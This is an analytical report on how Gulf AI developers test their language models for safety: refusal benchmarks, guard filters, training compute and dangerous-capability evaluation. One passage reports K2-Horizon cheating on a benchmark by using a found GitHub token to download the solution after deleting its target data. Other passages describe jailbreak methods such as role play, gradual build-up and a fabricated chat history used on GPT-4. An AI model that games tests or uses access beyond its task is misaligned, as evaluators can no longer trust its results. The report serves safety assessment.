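QCRI's first Fanar platform had two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters (*Fanar*, 2025). Fanar 2.0 replaces them with one 27-billion-parameter model, which QCRI made by further training Google's Gemma 3. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists no safety filter for the first generation, so the new filter, FanarGuard, is a substantial addition.

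The model's own safety training uses pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. To get the bad answers, QCRI used other developers' models that had no safety training. It also paired answers that users had disliked, taken from the platform's logs, with better ones. In total, QCRI used about 280,000 pairs, some from public datasets, to train Fanar to prefer the better kind of answer. It used separate examples to train the model to resist prompts that try to override its instructions and to admit when it does not know something.

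FanarGuard is separate from Fanar and checks both what users ask and what Fanar answers. It has 4 billion parameters, and QCRI trained it on 468,000 exchanges. It scores each exchange from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and, separately, on cultural alignment, so an operator can choose how strict to be on each.

Abbas and colleagues give examples of how the two scores work. A recipe for Caribbean cake with rum counts as safe but culturally misaligned. Writing a song in the style of the Quran counts as unsafe, and so does explaining how to build a fake antivirus program that steals its users' data. Because the harmlessness score covers both religious offence and computer crime, a good average on it does not show how well the filter catches the most dangerous requests.

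Still, FanarGuard addresses a real weakness in existing filters, since some that work well in English would miss a lot of harmful content in Arabic. QCRI compared it with other filters on five public benchmarks in English and Arabic, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful exchanges and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect filter. FanarGuard averaged 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. WildGuard, the best filter in English, fell from 0.86 to 0.57 in Arabic, and MD-Judge fell from 0.85 to 0.29. The largest version of PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, did about as well as FanarGuard in Arabic but has twice as many parameters.

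QCRI tested the language model itself with aiXamine, a suite of 46 benchmarks in nine categories. *aiXamine* (2026) groups the categories under safety and reliability, security and robustness, and privacy and fairness. Security here means a model's resistance to attacks and unusual inputs, not its ability to carry out attacks. The category called "safety and alignment" does not test for misalignment. In an example from an earlier paper, *aiXamine* (2025), a model passes a test in this category by refusing to explain how to make a bomb.

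Fanar scored 72.62 out of 100 overall, second of the nine models compared, behind Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But the overall score is a plain average of the nine categories, so avoiding invented facts counts as much as declining to help with a bomb.

On the individual measure of "safety and alignment", Fanar scored 86.51, the lowest of the nine models. Abbas and colleagues present this number as a sign of strong safeguards, without mentioning its rank. Google's version of Gemma 3, which starts from the same base model, scored 92.75, so QCRI's training seems to have produced a model more likely to answer harmful requests than Google's. Fanar resisted jailbreaks better than Google's model, scoring 59.72 against 47.99, and had the best score of the nine for not refusing harmless requests. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a service that filters requests before they reach the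 model, but the model alone is worse at refusing harmful requests than its overall rank suggests.

Fanar 2.0 can also use other software tools and carry out multi-step tasks. None of aiXamine's nine categories is devoted to how a model behaves when it uses tools, which is where loss of control would be most likely to show up. Fanar's ten internal tools do fairly harmless things such as translation and image generation, so QCRI does not need an elaborate test yet. It would need one if it let Fanar run code or access other people's systems.

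### Falcon and ALLaM

TII made Falcon-H1R by training a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model to reason through problems at length. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuning stage included some safety data, in a miscellaneous category with chat, instruction-following and tool use. Mathematics made up the largest part of the training. The report also has an appendix on safety evaluation, so TII did some safety testing before releasing the model.

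Falcon-H1R belongs to the Falcon-H1 family. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, 2025) presents the original models, which support 18 languages. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Hugging Face, 2026) announced three Arabic models in January 2026. A safety result for one model may not apply to the others, because further training can change how readily a model refuses.

The available scores for Humain's ALLaM come from other developers. QCRI tested the 7-billion-parameter version with aiXamine, alongside Fanar. Of the nine models tested, ALLaM scored highest in "safety and alignment" (98.14) and in resisting jailbreaks (81.57), where it was more than 20 points ahead of the next model. It also scored lowest for avoiding invented facts and refused harmless requests more often than most of the others. The Jais team's Arabic tests also included ALLaM.

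These scores do not apply to ALLaM 34B, Humain's larger model. It is unclear what Humain itself tested before releasing either version.

### The results side by side

In the table, "not reported" means that the safety chapter of a release report lacks this information. A dash marks an open question.

| Model | Safety training | Safety tests and scores | Test of biological, chemical, cyber or autonomous capability | Outside testers before release | Licence |
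|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, 32B (MBZUAI) | Not reported | 23 benchmarks, overall score 0.75 out of 1 | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Jais 2, 70B (MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras) | About 250,000 examples on offensive language and sensitive topics | 82.8% safe on general Arabic prompts, or 88% with a safety prompt | Not reported | Not reported | Apache 2.0, with advice against misuse |
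| Fanar 2.0, 27B (QCRI) | Pairs of good and bad answers, prompts that try to override instructions, separate filter | aiXamine, 72.62 out of 100 | Not reported | Not reported; QCRI describes safety evaluation as in-house | – |
| Falcon-H1R, 7B (TII) | Some safety data in fine-tuning | Safety evaluation in an appendix | – | – | – |
| ALLaM, 7B (Humain) | – | aiXamine, 70.96 out of 100 (QCRI's test) | – | – | – |

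No cell in the table is marked "reported as not done", because no developer says that it skipped a test. Such a statement would be more useful than silence, since outsiders could dispute the developer's reasons for not testing for biological capability, for example. QCRI comes closest when it says that it designed, built and operates every part of Fanar 2.0 itself, including safety evaluation. QCRI says this to show its independence from foreign companies, and it makes outside testing less likely but does not rule it out.

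Outsiders have tested some of these models after release. Abbas and colleagues gave Jais 2 an overall aiXamine score of 70.03, and *Jais 2* includes Arabic safety scores for Falcon-H1, ALLaM and the first Fanar. Testing by competitors is useful because they have no reason to flatter the model. But a bad result comes too late to stop the release, and the outside testers measured the same kinds of behaviour as the developers, so their work does not fill the gap in capability testing.

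Licences add little protection. Jais 2 has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and does not forbid particular purposes. The Jais team only advises against uses such as illegal activity, misinformation and high-stakes decisions without human oversight. TII was stricter with Falcon 2, which it released under its own version of the Apache licence with an acceptable use policy attached, according to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024). Zuo describes the licence for Falcon-H1 only as permissive and open-source. A ban on misuse might let TII sue a company that broke it, but it would not deter someone planning a biological attack.

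### How leading laboratories compare

Publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation was unusual even among the best-known developers in 2025. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found substantive testing for risks such as biological or cyber terrorism at only three of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of its reviewers complained that even these companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk. The institute's later *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of what developers published. One developer reported results on four sets of questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another reported figures on CyberGym, a test of cyber capability.

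MBZUAI and QCRI therefore had examples of this kind of reporting to follow, but they were in the same position as four of the seven companies in the index. The question sets are the more realistic example for them. A low score would be useful evidence that a model adds little danger, and a high score would be a good reason to test further before publishing the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks still cover few languages. Safety training outside English is also rare. A Gulf developer could start with the English tests, since K2 Think, Jais 2 and Fanar all work in English, but those tests would not show whether a model that refuses a request in English would comply with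 it in Arabic. QCRI's results with FanarGuard suggest that this is a serious concern, and that QCRI has the skills to build the missing Arabic tests, which would be valuable well beyond Qatar.

### G42's X-Risks Leaderboard

G42's X-Risks Leaderboard, which covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, is the closest the region has to a public dangerous-capability evaluation. Finance Middle East reports that it uses a safety evaluation suite from Inception. The safety chapters for K2 Think, Jais 2 and Fanar 2.0 have no separate category for chemistry or biology.

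It is unclear how the leaderboard scores models. The platform is supposed to find a model's "vulnerabilities", which could mean either that the model has dangerous knowledge or that users can talk it into helping them. The leaderboard is a dangerous-capability evaluation only if it measures the first.

It is also unclear which models the leaderboard ranks, whether any of them come from the four institutions, and whether G42 still maintains it. A leaderboard quickly becomes less useful without updates, because people move on to models it doesn't rank. G42's planned transparency reports, which are supposed to include key findings and risk assessments, could answer these questions, but it is uncertain whether G42 has published any.

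The leaderboard matters most for Jais 2, because Inception helped build the model and owns the evaluation suite. Yet the safety chapter of *Jais 2* contains no results from the suite. Inception may have run the tests and kept the results private, perhaps under G42's framework. If the suite measures only refusals, the team may have preferred an Arabic benchmark. Or the team may have judged Jais 2 too weak to be dangerous, a claim that would need its own evidence.

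## Whether the models are capable enough to need these tests

The best defence of the Gulf developers is that their models are too weak to be worth testing. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with the leading models of mid-2025 completed the core virus tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. If models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made so little measurable difference, a 27-billion-parameter Arabic model should make even less. Anyone planning an attack could also download a stronger open model from elsewhere. On this view, QCRI or TII would use scarce staff to run the tests and learn little from them.

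This defence depends on how capable the models are, and it works much better for some of them than for others.

### Training compute

A common rough guide to a model's capability is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. During training, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the model is corrected. Models called mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count toward the total.

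*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that TII trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table applies the same formula to figures from *K2-V2* (2025), *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Jais 2* and Abbas and colleagues. MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, in September 2026.

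| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (TII) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| K2-V2, 70B (MBZUAI) | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion, pre-training only | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 51% |
| K2-Horizon 32B (MBZUAI) | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| K2-Horizon 375B (MBZUAI) | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
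| Jais 2, 70B (MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras) | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9.2 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Fanar-27B (QCRI) | 27 billion | 120 billion, excluding Google's training of Gemma 3 | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.2% |

The last column uses 10²⁵ FLOP because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses a systemic risk. Every model in the table is below this threshold. Falcon-H1-34B would have needed about 49 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than twice as many as any model in the table was trained on, so it is almost certainly below it too. The same calculation applies to Humain's ALLaM 34B, which is the same size.

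Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). The Grok 4 estimate is roughly 100 times the one for K2-V2. Judged by compute alone, the Gulf models are well behind the frontier.

### TII's turn to smaller models

TII once tried to compete with the leading AI developers. It trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips and claimed in 2023 that the model was one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large.

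Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of TII's parent council, ATRC, said at a conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 that TII had initially competed at the frontier and then shifted more of its attention to smaller, specialised models. He explained that 70% to 80% of what businesses need does not require an extremely large model (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026). At the same event, he promised a greater focus on practical uses (Gulf News, *AI Everything 2026 highlights UAE's pragmatic approach to robotics and AI*, 2026). TII's releases fit his account. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters, the Falcon-H1 family ranges from 0.5 to 34 billion, and some later research models have only 90 million.

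Al Bannai's statement supports the argument that TII no longer makes frontier models as the Seoul commitments define them. But a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily take less compute to train, and it is not necessarily less capable. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 18.5 trillion tokens would use as much compute as Falcon-180B did. Zuo presents TII's own results, in which Falcon-H1-34B matches or outperforms models with about 70 billion parameters, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version performs on a par with typical 7-billion-parameter models from 2024.

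### What the compute estimates miss

Compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. MBZUAI's flagship model, K2-Horizon, took less than half as much compute as K2-V2, which came out nine months earlier. Yet 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that K2-Horizon scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, changes the index over time, so scores are comparable only within the same version.

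The formula leaves out some of the compute, which is part of the explanation. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens were synthetic, and the estimate does not include the compute used to generate them. It also omits the reinforcement learning that MBZUAI used to improve the model's search, tool use and scientific reasoning.

MBZUAI's own comparisons put the flagship fairly close to some commercial models, although the gap varies a lot by task:

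| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (long tasks on a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

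The gap to the strongest models is larger. In MBZUAI's test of finding mistakes in mathematics papers, K2-Horizon found 35.7% of the known mistakes and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. Astra reported far more problems per paper, which helped its score because the test does not penalise false alarms, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. K2-Horizon is therefore not a frontier model. However, it is close enough to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both test for dangerous capabilities, that the claim that it is too weak to matter needs evidence.

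MBZUAI used an AI judge to check the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that had passed for cheating, and the judge flagged 24. In one, the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software code, and used it to find the benchmark's public files and download the solution. This was far less serious than OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and the files were public. But it shows that a Gulf model can already find and use an unintended route to a goal over many steps, which is a reason to test it for autonomous behaviour as well as for knowledge of weapons.

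The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model's capability can also increase after release, because reasoning models do better when they have more computing power to work through a problem. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites a finding that extra computation can let a small model outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model can already partly solve. But extra computation will not teach a model about a pathogen it knows nothing about.

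In tests by Chaabane and colleagues, TII's reasoning model Falcon-H1R produced long answers 20% to 100% faster than a similar-sized Qwen model when handling many requests at once. Testing Falcon-H1R with a short limit on its reasoning could therefore underestimate what it can do for a user who lets it reason longer.

Each year, a smaller model can also reach a given level of capability. The original K2 Think, with 32 billion parameters, answered 71% of GPQA Diamond correctly in September 2025. A year later, the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored 75.6%, and the 3.7-billion-parameter version scored 68.9%. The test conditions differed, so the small gaps mean little, but MBZUAI now gets roughly the same result from a much smaller model. A rule that exempts every model below a certain size would therefore exempt increasingly capable models over time.

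### Open weights and stronger alternatives

MBZUAI released the finished K2-Horizon models along with their training data, code and 380 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Some checkpoints come from before the final stages, when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a user may not need to remove its refusals. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) lists Hugging Face and several cloud companies among the places to get or use them.

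MBZUAI cannot recall the weights, so it has to consider what people could do with them using future tools. Monitoring will not help much, because a compressed version of the 36-billion-parameter model runs on a desktop Mac, where only its owner sees the requests.

The most convincing part of the defence is that stronger open models already exist. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, beats K2-Horizon on most of MBZUAI's tests. An attacker without access to K2-Horizon could use GLM-5.2 instead, so releasing K2-Horizon probably adds little risk of misuse. The added risk would be smaller still for Jais 2 or Fanar, unless one of them were unusually helpful in Arabic.

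But the comparison with other developers' models has to cover dangerous skills, because a model can be behind on general benchmarks and ahead at one particular task. It also shows only that a release adds little to an existing danger, and if every developer cites someone else's model, nobody measures the danger itself. Nor does it help with misalignment, because a bank that gives K2-Horizon access to its systems is exposed to that model's behaviour even if better models were available.

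### Who should test a model built on another developer's base

Most of Fanar-27B's knowledge presumably comes from its base model, Google's Gemma 3. Google used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for every trillion tokens in Gemma's training, more than eight times the compute QCRI added in total. Fanar's entry in the compute table therefore measures only QCRI's work and is almost useless for judging the finished model's capability.

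Testing is arguably Google's job, because Google knows how it trained Gemma, has much larger safety teams and can withhold a dangerous base model from every developer who would build on it. Google also knows that others will retrain the model, so its tests should include versions with the refusals removed.

However, Google cannot test the changes QCRI makes afterwards. QCRI added reasoning in Arabic and the ability to call software tools, and its version is more likely than Google's to answer harmful requests. It makes sense for Google to test the base model thoroughly and for QCRI to test the effect of its changes. QCRI could put the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cyberattack to Gemma and Fanar. If the scores matched, Google's results would largely apply to Fanar. If Fanar scored higher, or Google had published nothing useful, QCRI would need to do more before releasing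 it.

QCRI cannot easily leave everything to Google, because Abbas and colleagues stress that its platform has "no dependency on external AI providers". At the Abu Dhabi conference, Al Bannai asked how anyone could understand the limitations of an AI "brain" they had not built. He was arguing for national control of AI, but the same question applies to a national model built on a foreign one.

MBZUAI was in a weaker position with the original K2 Think, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba was not among the twelve developers whose safety policies METR listed in December 2025, so MBZUAI may have had no earlier tests of the base model to rely on. WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) reports that MBZUAI built the second version on its own K2-V2. MBZUAI made both the base and the final version of the second K2 Think and of K2-Horizon,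 so it has no other developer to share the testing with.

### Which tests would be proportionate

Some models don't need dangerous-capability tests. The smallest K2-Horizon model scored 27.3% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give about 25%, so it would be little help with biological weapons. TII's speech recogniser and document reader are even clearer cases. For models like these, a sentence explaining why the developer skipped the tests would be enough.

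General models such as Falcon-H1-34B, Jais 2, Fanar-27B and ALLaM 34B should get the inexpensive tests, which are expert-written questions on hazardous biology and chemistry and practical hacking exercises. The developer should first remove the model's refusals, then let it reason at length and report its scores alongside those of the base model and a strong open model. This would take some specialist help but no laboratory. Falcon-H1R belongs in this group despite its small size, because people would use it for its reasoning.

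The K2-Horizon flagship needs more testing. MBZUAI's safety evaluation covers harmful requests in chat and malicious tasks given to the model as an agent, with its refusal training intact. Among direct requests for harm, the model was weakest at refusing to help with cyberattacks. It is also good at command-line work, so MBZUAI should first test whether it can break into systems with known flaws. MBZUAI already runs its agent tests on isolated, disposable machines, so it has much of the necessary equipment. It should also retrain a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible and invite outside testers to try it before publishing the weights of a successor.

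None of these models currently warrants a laboratory trial with novices. A high score on the biology questions would justify the next step, a study of whether novices can write a workable laboratory plan with the model's help. If a new trial clearly showed that recent models help beginners, developers should worry at a lower score. A developer that kept its weights private could reasonably do less before release.

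## Refusal benchmarks from MBZUAI, QCRI and others

Researchers at MBZUAI and QCRI already have experience with safety testing. An MBZUAI group published its first refusal benchmark in 2023 and later extended it to Chinese and Arabic. QCRI has an Arabic prompt set and a moderation filter, and two outside teams have compared Gulf models using their own prompt sets. Only one of the four Arabic prompt sets has a category for weapons of mass destruction, and it tests whether a model refuses such requests without measuring the model's knowledge of these weapons.

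### Do-Not-Answer and its descendants

The core MBZUAI group is Yuxia Wang, Haonan Li, Xudong Han, Preslav Nakov and Timothy Baldwin. Wang, Li and Han also list an affiliation with LibrAI, an Abu Dhabi company. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) start from the concern that models could help with cyberattacks or terrorism, and say developers need "dangerous capability evaluations". The idea was therefore familiar at MBZUAI two years before K2 Think, although the dataset they built tests safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities.

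Do-Not-Answer is a set of 939 English questions covering 12 types of harm, from leaking private information to assisting illegal activities. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the questions. It usually declined to produce harmful ones, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already started listing them. They then filled in templates with names, religions and organisations, and rewrote or dropped questions that a model could reasonably answer.

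Three people graded the answers of six models. An answer usually counted as harmless if the model refused, disputed the question's premise, replied with suitable caution or said it could not answer. Meta's Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers (0.3%), GPT-4 gave 23, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 gave the most, 85 (9.1%). The researchers also trained a small classifier that judged answers about as well as GPT-4, which made later testing cheaper.

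Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused everything would rank first on their benchmark. The group's 2024 Chinese version addressed this by adding harmless questions that contain sensitive words. It also added indirect versions of the harmful questions. The grader checked each answer against one to five questions specific to the type of risk. Llama 2 was the most harmful model in Chinese, although it had been the safest in English.

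The Arabic version has 5,799 questions and is described in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024). Ashraf, Wang and colleagues translated 2,726 general questions from the Chinese set and replaced Chinese references with Arab ones, such as the technology company Tencent with the Saudi dairy company Almarai. A native Arabic speaker then drafted 1,024 questions about the region. Each has an indirect version and a harmless version, so about a third of the dataset tests whether models refuse too much.

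The general questions seem to be mostly the English ones, adapted twice. Both datasets have 132 direct questions on illegal activities, 71 on unethical or unsafe actions and 40 on disinformation, and the other counts are also close. So when the Jais team evaluated Jais 2 on the Arabic dataset, the test probably still included questions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023.

GPT-4o graded the answers of five models, including its own. On the general questions, it marked 14.5% of its own answers as harmful, the lowest rate, and 35.3% of those from the Arabic model AceGPT, the highest. The older Jais 30B had the second-lowest rate, 17.7%, but it had the advantage of extra filters on the public website where the team tested it, and its developers had used Do-Not-Answer in its safety training.

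The rates were much higher on regional questions, where "harmful" often means politically one-sided. In one example, a user asks whether the Lebanese government overlooks corruption for personal gain, and Jais replies that the government acts against corrupt officials. GPT-4o marked this answer safe from the government's perspective and unsafe from the opposition's. More than half of the dataset is regional, including 1,101 questions on politically sensitive topics, so an overall score depends more on how a model discusses Arab politics and culture than on whether it would help a criminal.

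Ashraf and colleagues conclude that models are far more vulnerable in Arabic, giving harmful answers 25–56% of the time, compared with less than 4% in English and Chinese. This comparison is weak because the earlier English and Chinese tests used different models and had no questions on Arab politics, and ChatGLM2's rate in English was 9.1%, above the stated 4%.

To check the grader, the group had one native speaker per language grade 300 answers by hand. The published accuracy rates imply that the Arabic speaker found 31 unsafe answers and the English speaker found 43. The two speakers may have had different standards, and the answers may not have come from the same models, but these counts are hardly evidence that Arabic is much worse. GPT-4o flagged 42 of the Arabic answers, and the Arabic speaker agreed with only 23 of those flags. In *Jais 2*, the Jais team also blames false positives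 for the finding about Arabic.

### Libra-Leaderboard

LibrAI also produced a ranking, with support from MBZUAI, that covers 26 models and 57 datasets. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a balanced ranking of safety and capability.

Combining safety and capability scores is a sensible response to the problem with Do-Not-Answer, because a model that refuses everything is useless. A balanced ranking has to put a model that scores 60 on both ahead of one that scores 100 on safety and 20 on capability. A plain average would not be enough, since it would give both models 60.

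It is unclear whether any of the 57 datasets measures dangerous capability, or whether LibrAI still updates the ranking. A leaderboard's capability score normally covers general skills such as reasoning and mathematics. If this one does too, a developer could raise its ranking by making a model better at science, even if the model also became more useful to someone building a weapon. To be useful for assessing catastrophic risk, the ranking would need to report dangerous skills separately and lower the scores of open-weight models that have them.

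### AraSafe and FanarGuard

QCRI's AraSafe (Hamdy Mubarak, Abubakr Mohamed and Majd Hawasly, 2025) consists of 12,141 prompts that people wrote in Arabic through a web page. Two annotators labelled each prompt, and 1,254 were harmful. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the prompts from several Arabic datasets into standard hazard categories. It matches AraSafe's prompts to violent crime, hate, privacy and sexual content, and finds no prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in AraSafe or in MBZUAI's Arabic dataset.

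Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) had a panel of language models score FanarGuard's training examples. They also wrote more than 1,000 prompts about Arab cultural norms and had people rate the answers. FanarGuard's ratings were closer to the human ratings than the human ratings were to one another.

Abbas and colleagues explain that QCRI generated FanarGuard's cultural training examples itself but took the safety examples from public collections, so QCRI's original contribution is mainly cultural. FanarGuard may well block a request about nerve agents, but its ability to do so depends on what other people put in those collections.

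### Two comparisons of Gulf models

Neither comparison comes from the four institutions. SalamahBench comes from Compumacy, an AI company in Cairo, and universities in Saudi Arabia, the United States and the United Kingdom. The Arabic Safety Index comes from the company AI Astrolabe. M Saiful Bari, a member of its team, is also the first author of the original paper on ALLaM, one of the models in the comparison.

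The September 2026 version of SalamahBench has 8,270 harmful prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues collected them from existing datasets, including AraSafe and MBZUAI's Arabic dataset, and sorted them into 11 hazard categories and a group for everything else. They translated each prompt into five regional varieties of Arabic because few people speak standard Arabic in everyday life.

Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful prompts, so a translated benchmark can lose some of its most dangerous content, which matters for catastrophic risk. When the team translated its prompts into regional Arabic, the translation model refused 157 times. The team retried with the same model, then with another, and got translations for all but two.

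Abdelnasser and colleagues tested models from all four Gulf institutions, but tested Jais 2, Falcon-H1R and the first Fanar only in standard Arabic. They tested ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1 (an Arabic-English model from the Applied Innovation Center) in all six varieties. A filter called Qwen3Guard classified the answers, and in the main results, both unsafe and "controversial" answers count as failures.

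The Arabic Safety Index is smaller and harder, with 801 prompts in standard Arabic. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) had human experts try to get the most harmful answer they could from a model, and recorded the prompts that worked best. Some asked directly, while others used stories, role play or a gradual build-up. People graded seven models' answers on a four-level scale from safe to extremely unsafe.

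The weapons categories also differ in scope. The SalamahBench category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Arabic Safety Index category covers firearms, explosives and other illegal weapons. The latter makes up 5.7% of the index's prompts, or about 46.

The table's Arabic Safety Index results come from a chart in an earlier workshop version, *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2025), with the bars read in the order of the legend. Its SalamahBench results are for standard Arabic, and the overall figure is an average across the 11 categories.

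| Model | Test | Unsafe answers overall | Unsafe answers on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Arabic Safety Index | 32% | 54% |
| ALLaM 7B | Arabic Safety Index | 42% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic Safety Index | 47% | 91% |
| Fanar, first generation | Arabic Safety Index | 50% | 76% |
| Jais 30B | Arabic Safety Index | 51% | 85% |
| Mistral Saba | Arabic Safety Index | 55% | 98% |
| Command R7B Arabic | Arabic Safety Index | 57% | 98% |
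| ALLaM 2, 7B | SalamahBench | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| Fanar 2, 27B | SalamahBench | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Karnak 1, 41B | SalamahBench | 21.5% | 42.9% |

All three models tested in SalamahBench did worse on weapons than overall. ALLaM 2 had the best overall score but gave more unsafe answers about weapons than Fanar 2, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

The rates in the two tests are not directly comparable. The Arabic Safety Index experts kept the prompts that worked, so 76% does not mean that ALLaM would help three out of four people who asked about weapons. With only 46 prompts, the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 86%. Still, the attacks did not need much skill, since asking directly was among the most effective methods. When the experts asked directly, Jais 30B answered safely only 26% of the time.

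How safe a model appears can also depend heavily on the test. A 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM had a near-perfect "safety and alignment" score in QCRI's aiXamine tests but gave unsafe answers to 42% of the prompts in the Arabic Safety Index.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Abed and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged only about 22% of the answers that people had marked unsafe. In the MBZUAI group's sample, it flagged 74% of the unsafe answers but also many safe ones. The MBZUAI group gave GPT-4o specific questions for each type of risk, which may explain part of the difference.

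SalamahBench checked its judges against 1,440 answers that people had labelled. Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the unsafe answers, compared with 23% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for PolyGuard. The sample probably favours Qwen3Guard, because it deliberately included many answers that at least one filter had flagged. But the gap is large, and the choice of judge changes the ranking. Karnak 1 looks the least safe of the three models when Qwen3Guard is the judge and the safest when PolyGuard is. PolyGuard's low score is also surprising because it did about as well as FanarGuard in QCRI's Arabic tests. Good results on public benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a filter works on answers from new models.

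### What a 95% refusal rate leaves out

The SalamahBench weapons category covers help with building or using weapons of mass destruction, and the published percentages fit a category of 231 prompts. Two models could each refuse 95% of these prompts even if one was so weak in biology that it would make up a useless procedure when it complied, while the other could draw on the research literature and spot a beginner's mistakes. Their refusal rates would not show that only the second could help someone build a weapon.

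Let *r* be the share of requests that a model refuses, and *k* the share for which its answer would really help. Assume for simplicity that *k* is the same for refused and answered requests. Someone using the developer's own service then gets real help with (1 − *r*) × *k* of their requests, while someone who downloads the weights and removes the refusals gets real help with *k* of them.

A refusal benchmark measures the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. If a model refuses 95% of them, a service that hosts it gives real help with at most 5%. But if someone downloads the model and removes its refusals, it could give real help with anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on its capabilities. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures that percentage.

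Even the 5% limit may not hold against someone who keeps rewording a request. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 20 would get at least one answer 64% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent. A model that refuses one wording is likely to refuse similar ones, which would lower that figure, but attackers also learn from their failures, which could raise it.

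The model in this example would still answer about 12 of the 231 prompts. Those answers could reveal something about its knowledge, but only if an expert checked whether the instructions would work. SalamahBench's annotators recorded whether each answer was safe, whether it was a refusal and which variety of Arabic it was in. They did not have to record whether it was correct.

Some benchmarks don't even separate *r* from ignorance. In Do-Not-Answer, a model that says it does not know gets the same credit as one that refuses. A vague answer can also pass as safe because it gives the user nothing to act on. Making such a model more knowledgeable could therefore lower its safety score, even if it refused just as often.

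ALLaM 2's rate of unsafe answers on weapons falls from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in the regional varieties. The model may be better at recognising dangerous requests in these varieties, or it may understand the requests less well and give vaguer answers. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the score alone, and the two have very different implications for a developer.

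### What the benchmarks contribute

Someone who wants to hurt others but has little technical skill may give up after a few refusals if they can use a model only through the developer's own service. Developers can use a benchmark to find the topics and wordings that the model does not refuse. The developers of the first Jais model used MBZUAI's Do-Not-Answer to train the model to handle harmful requests.

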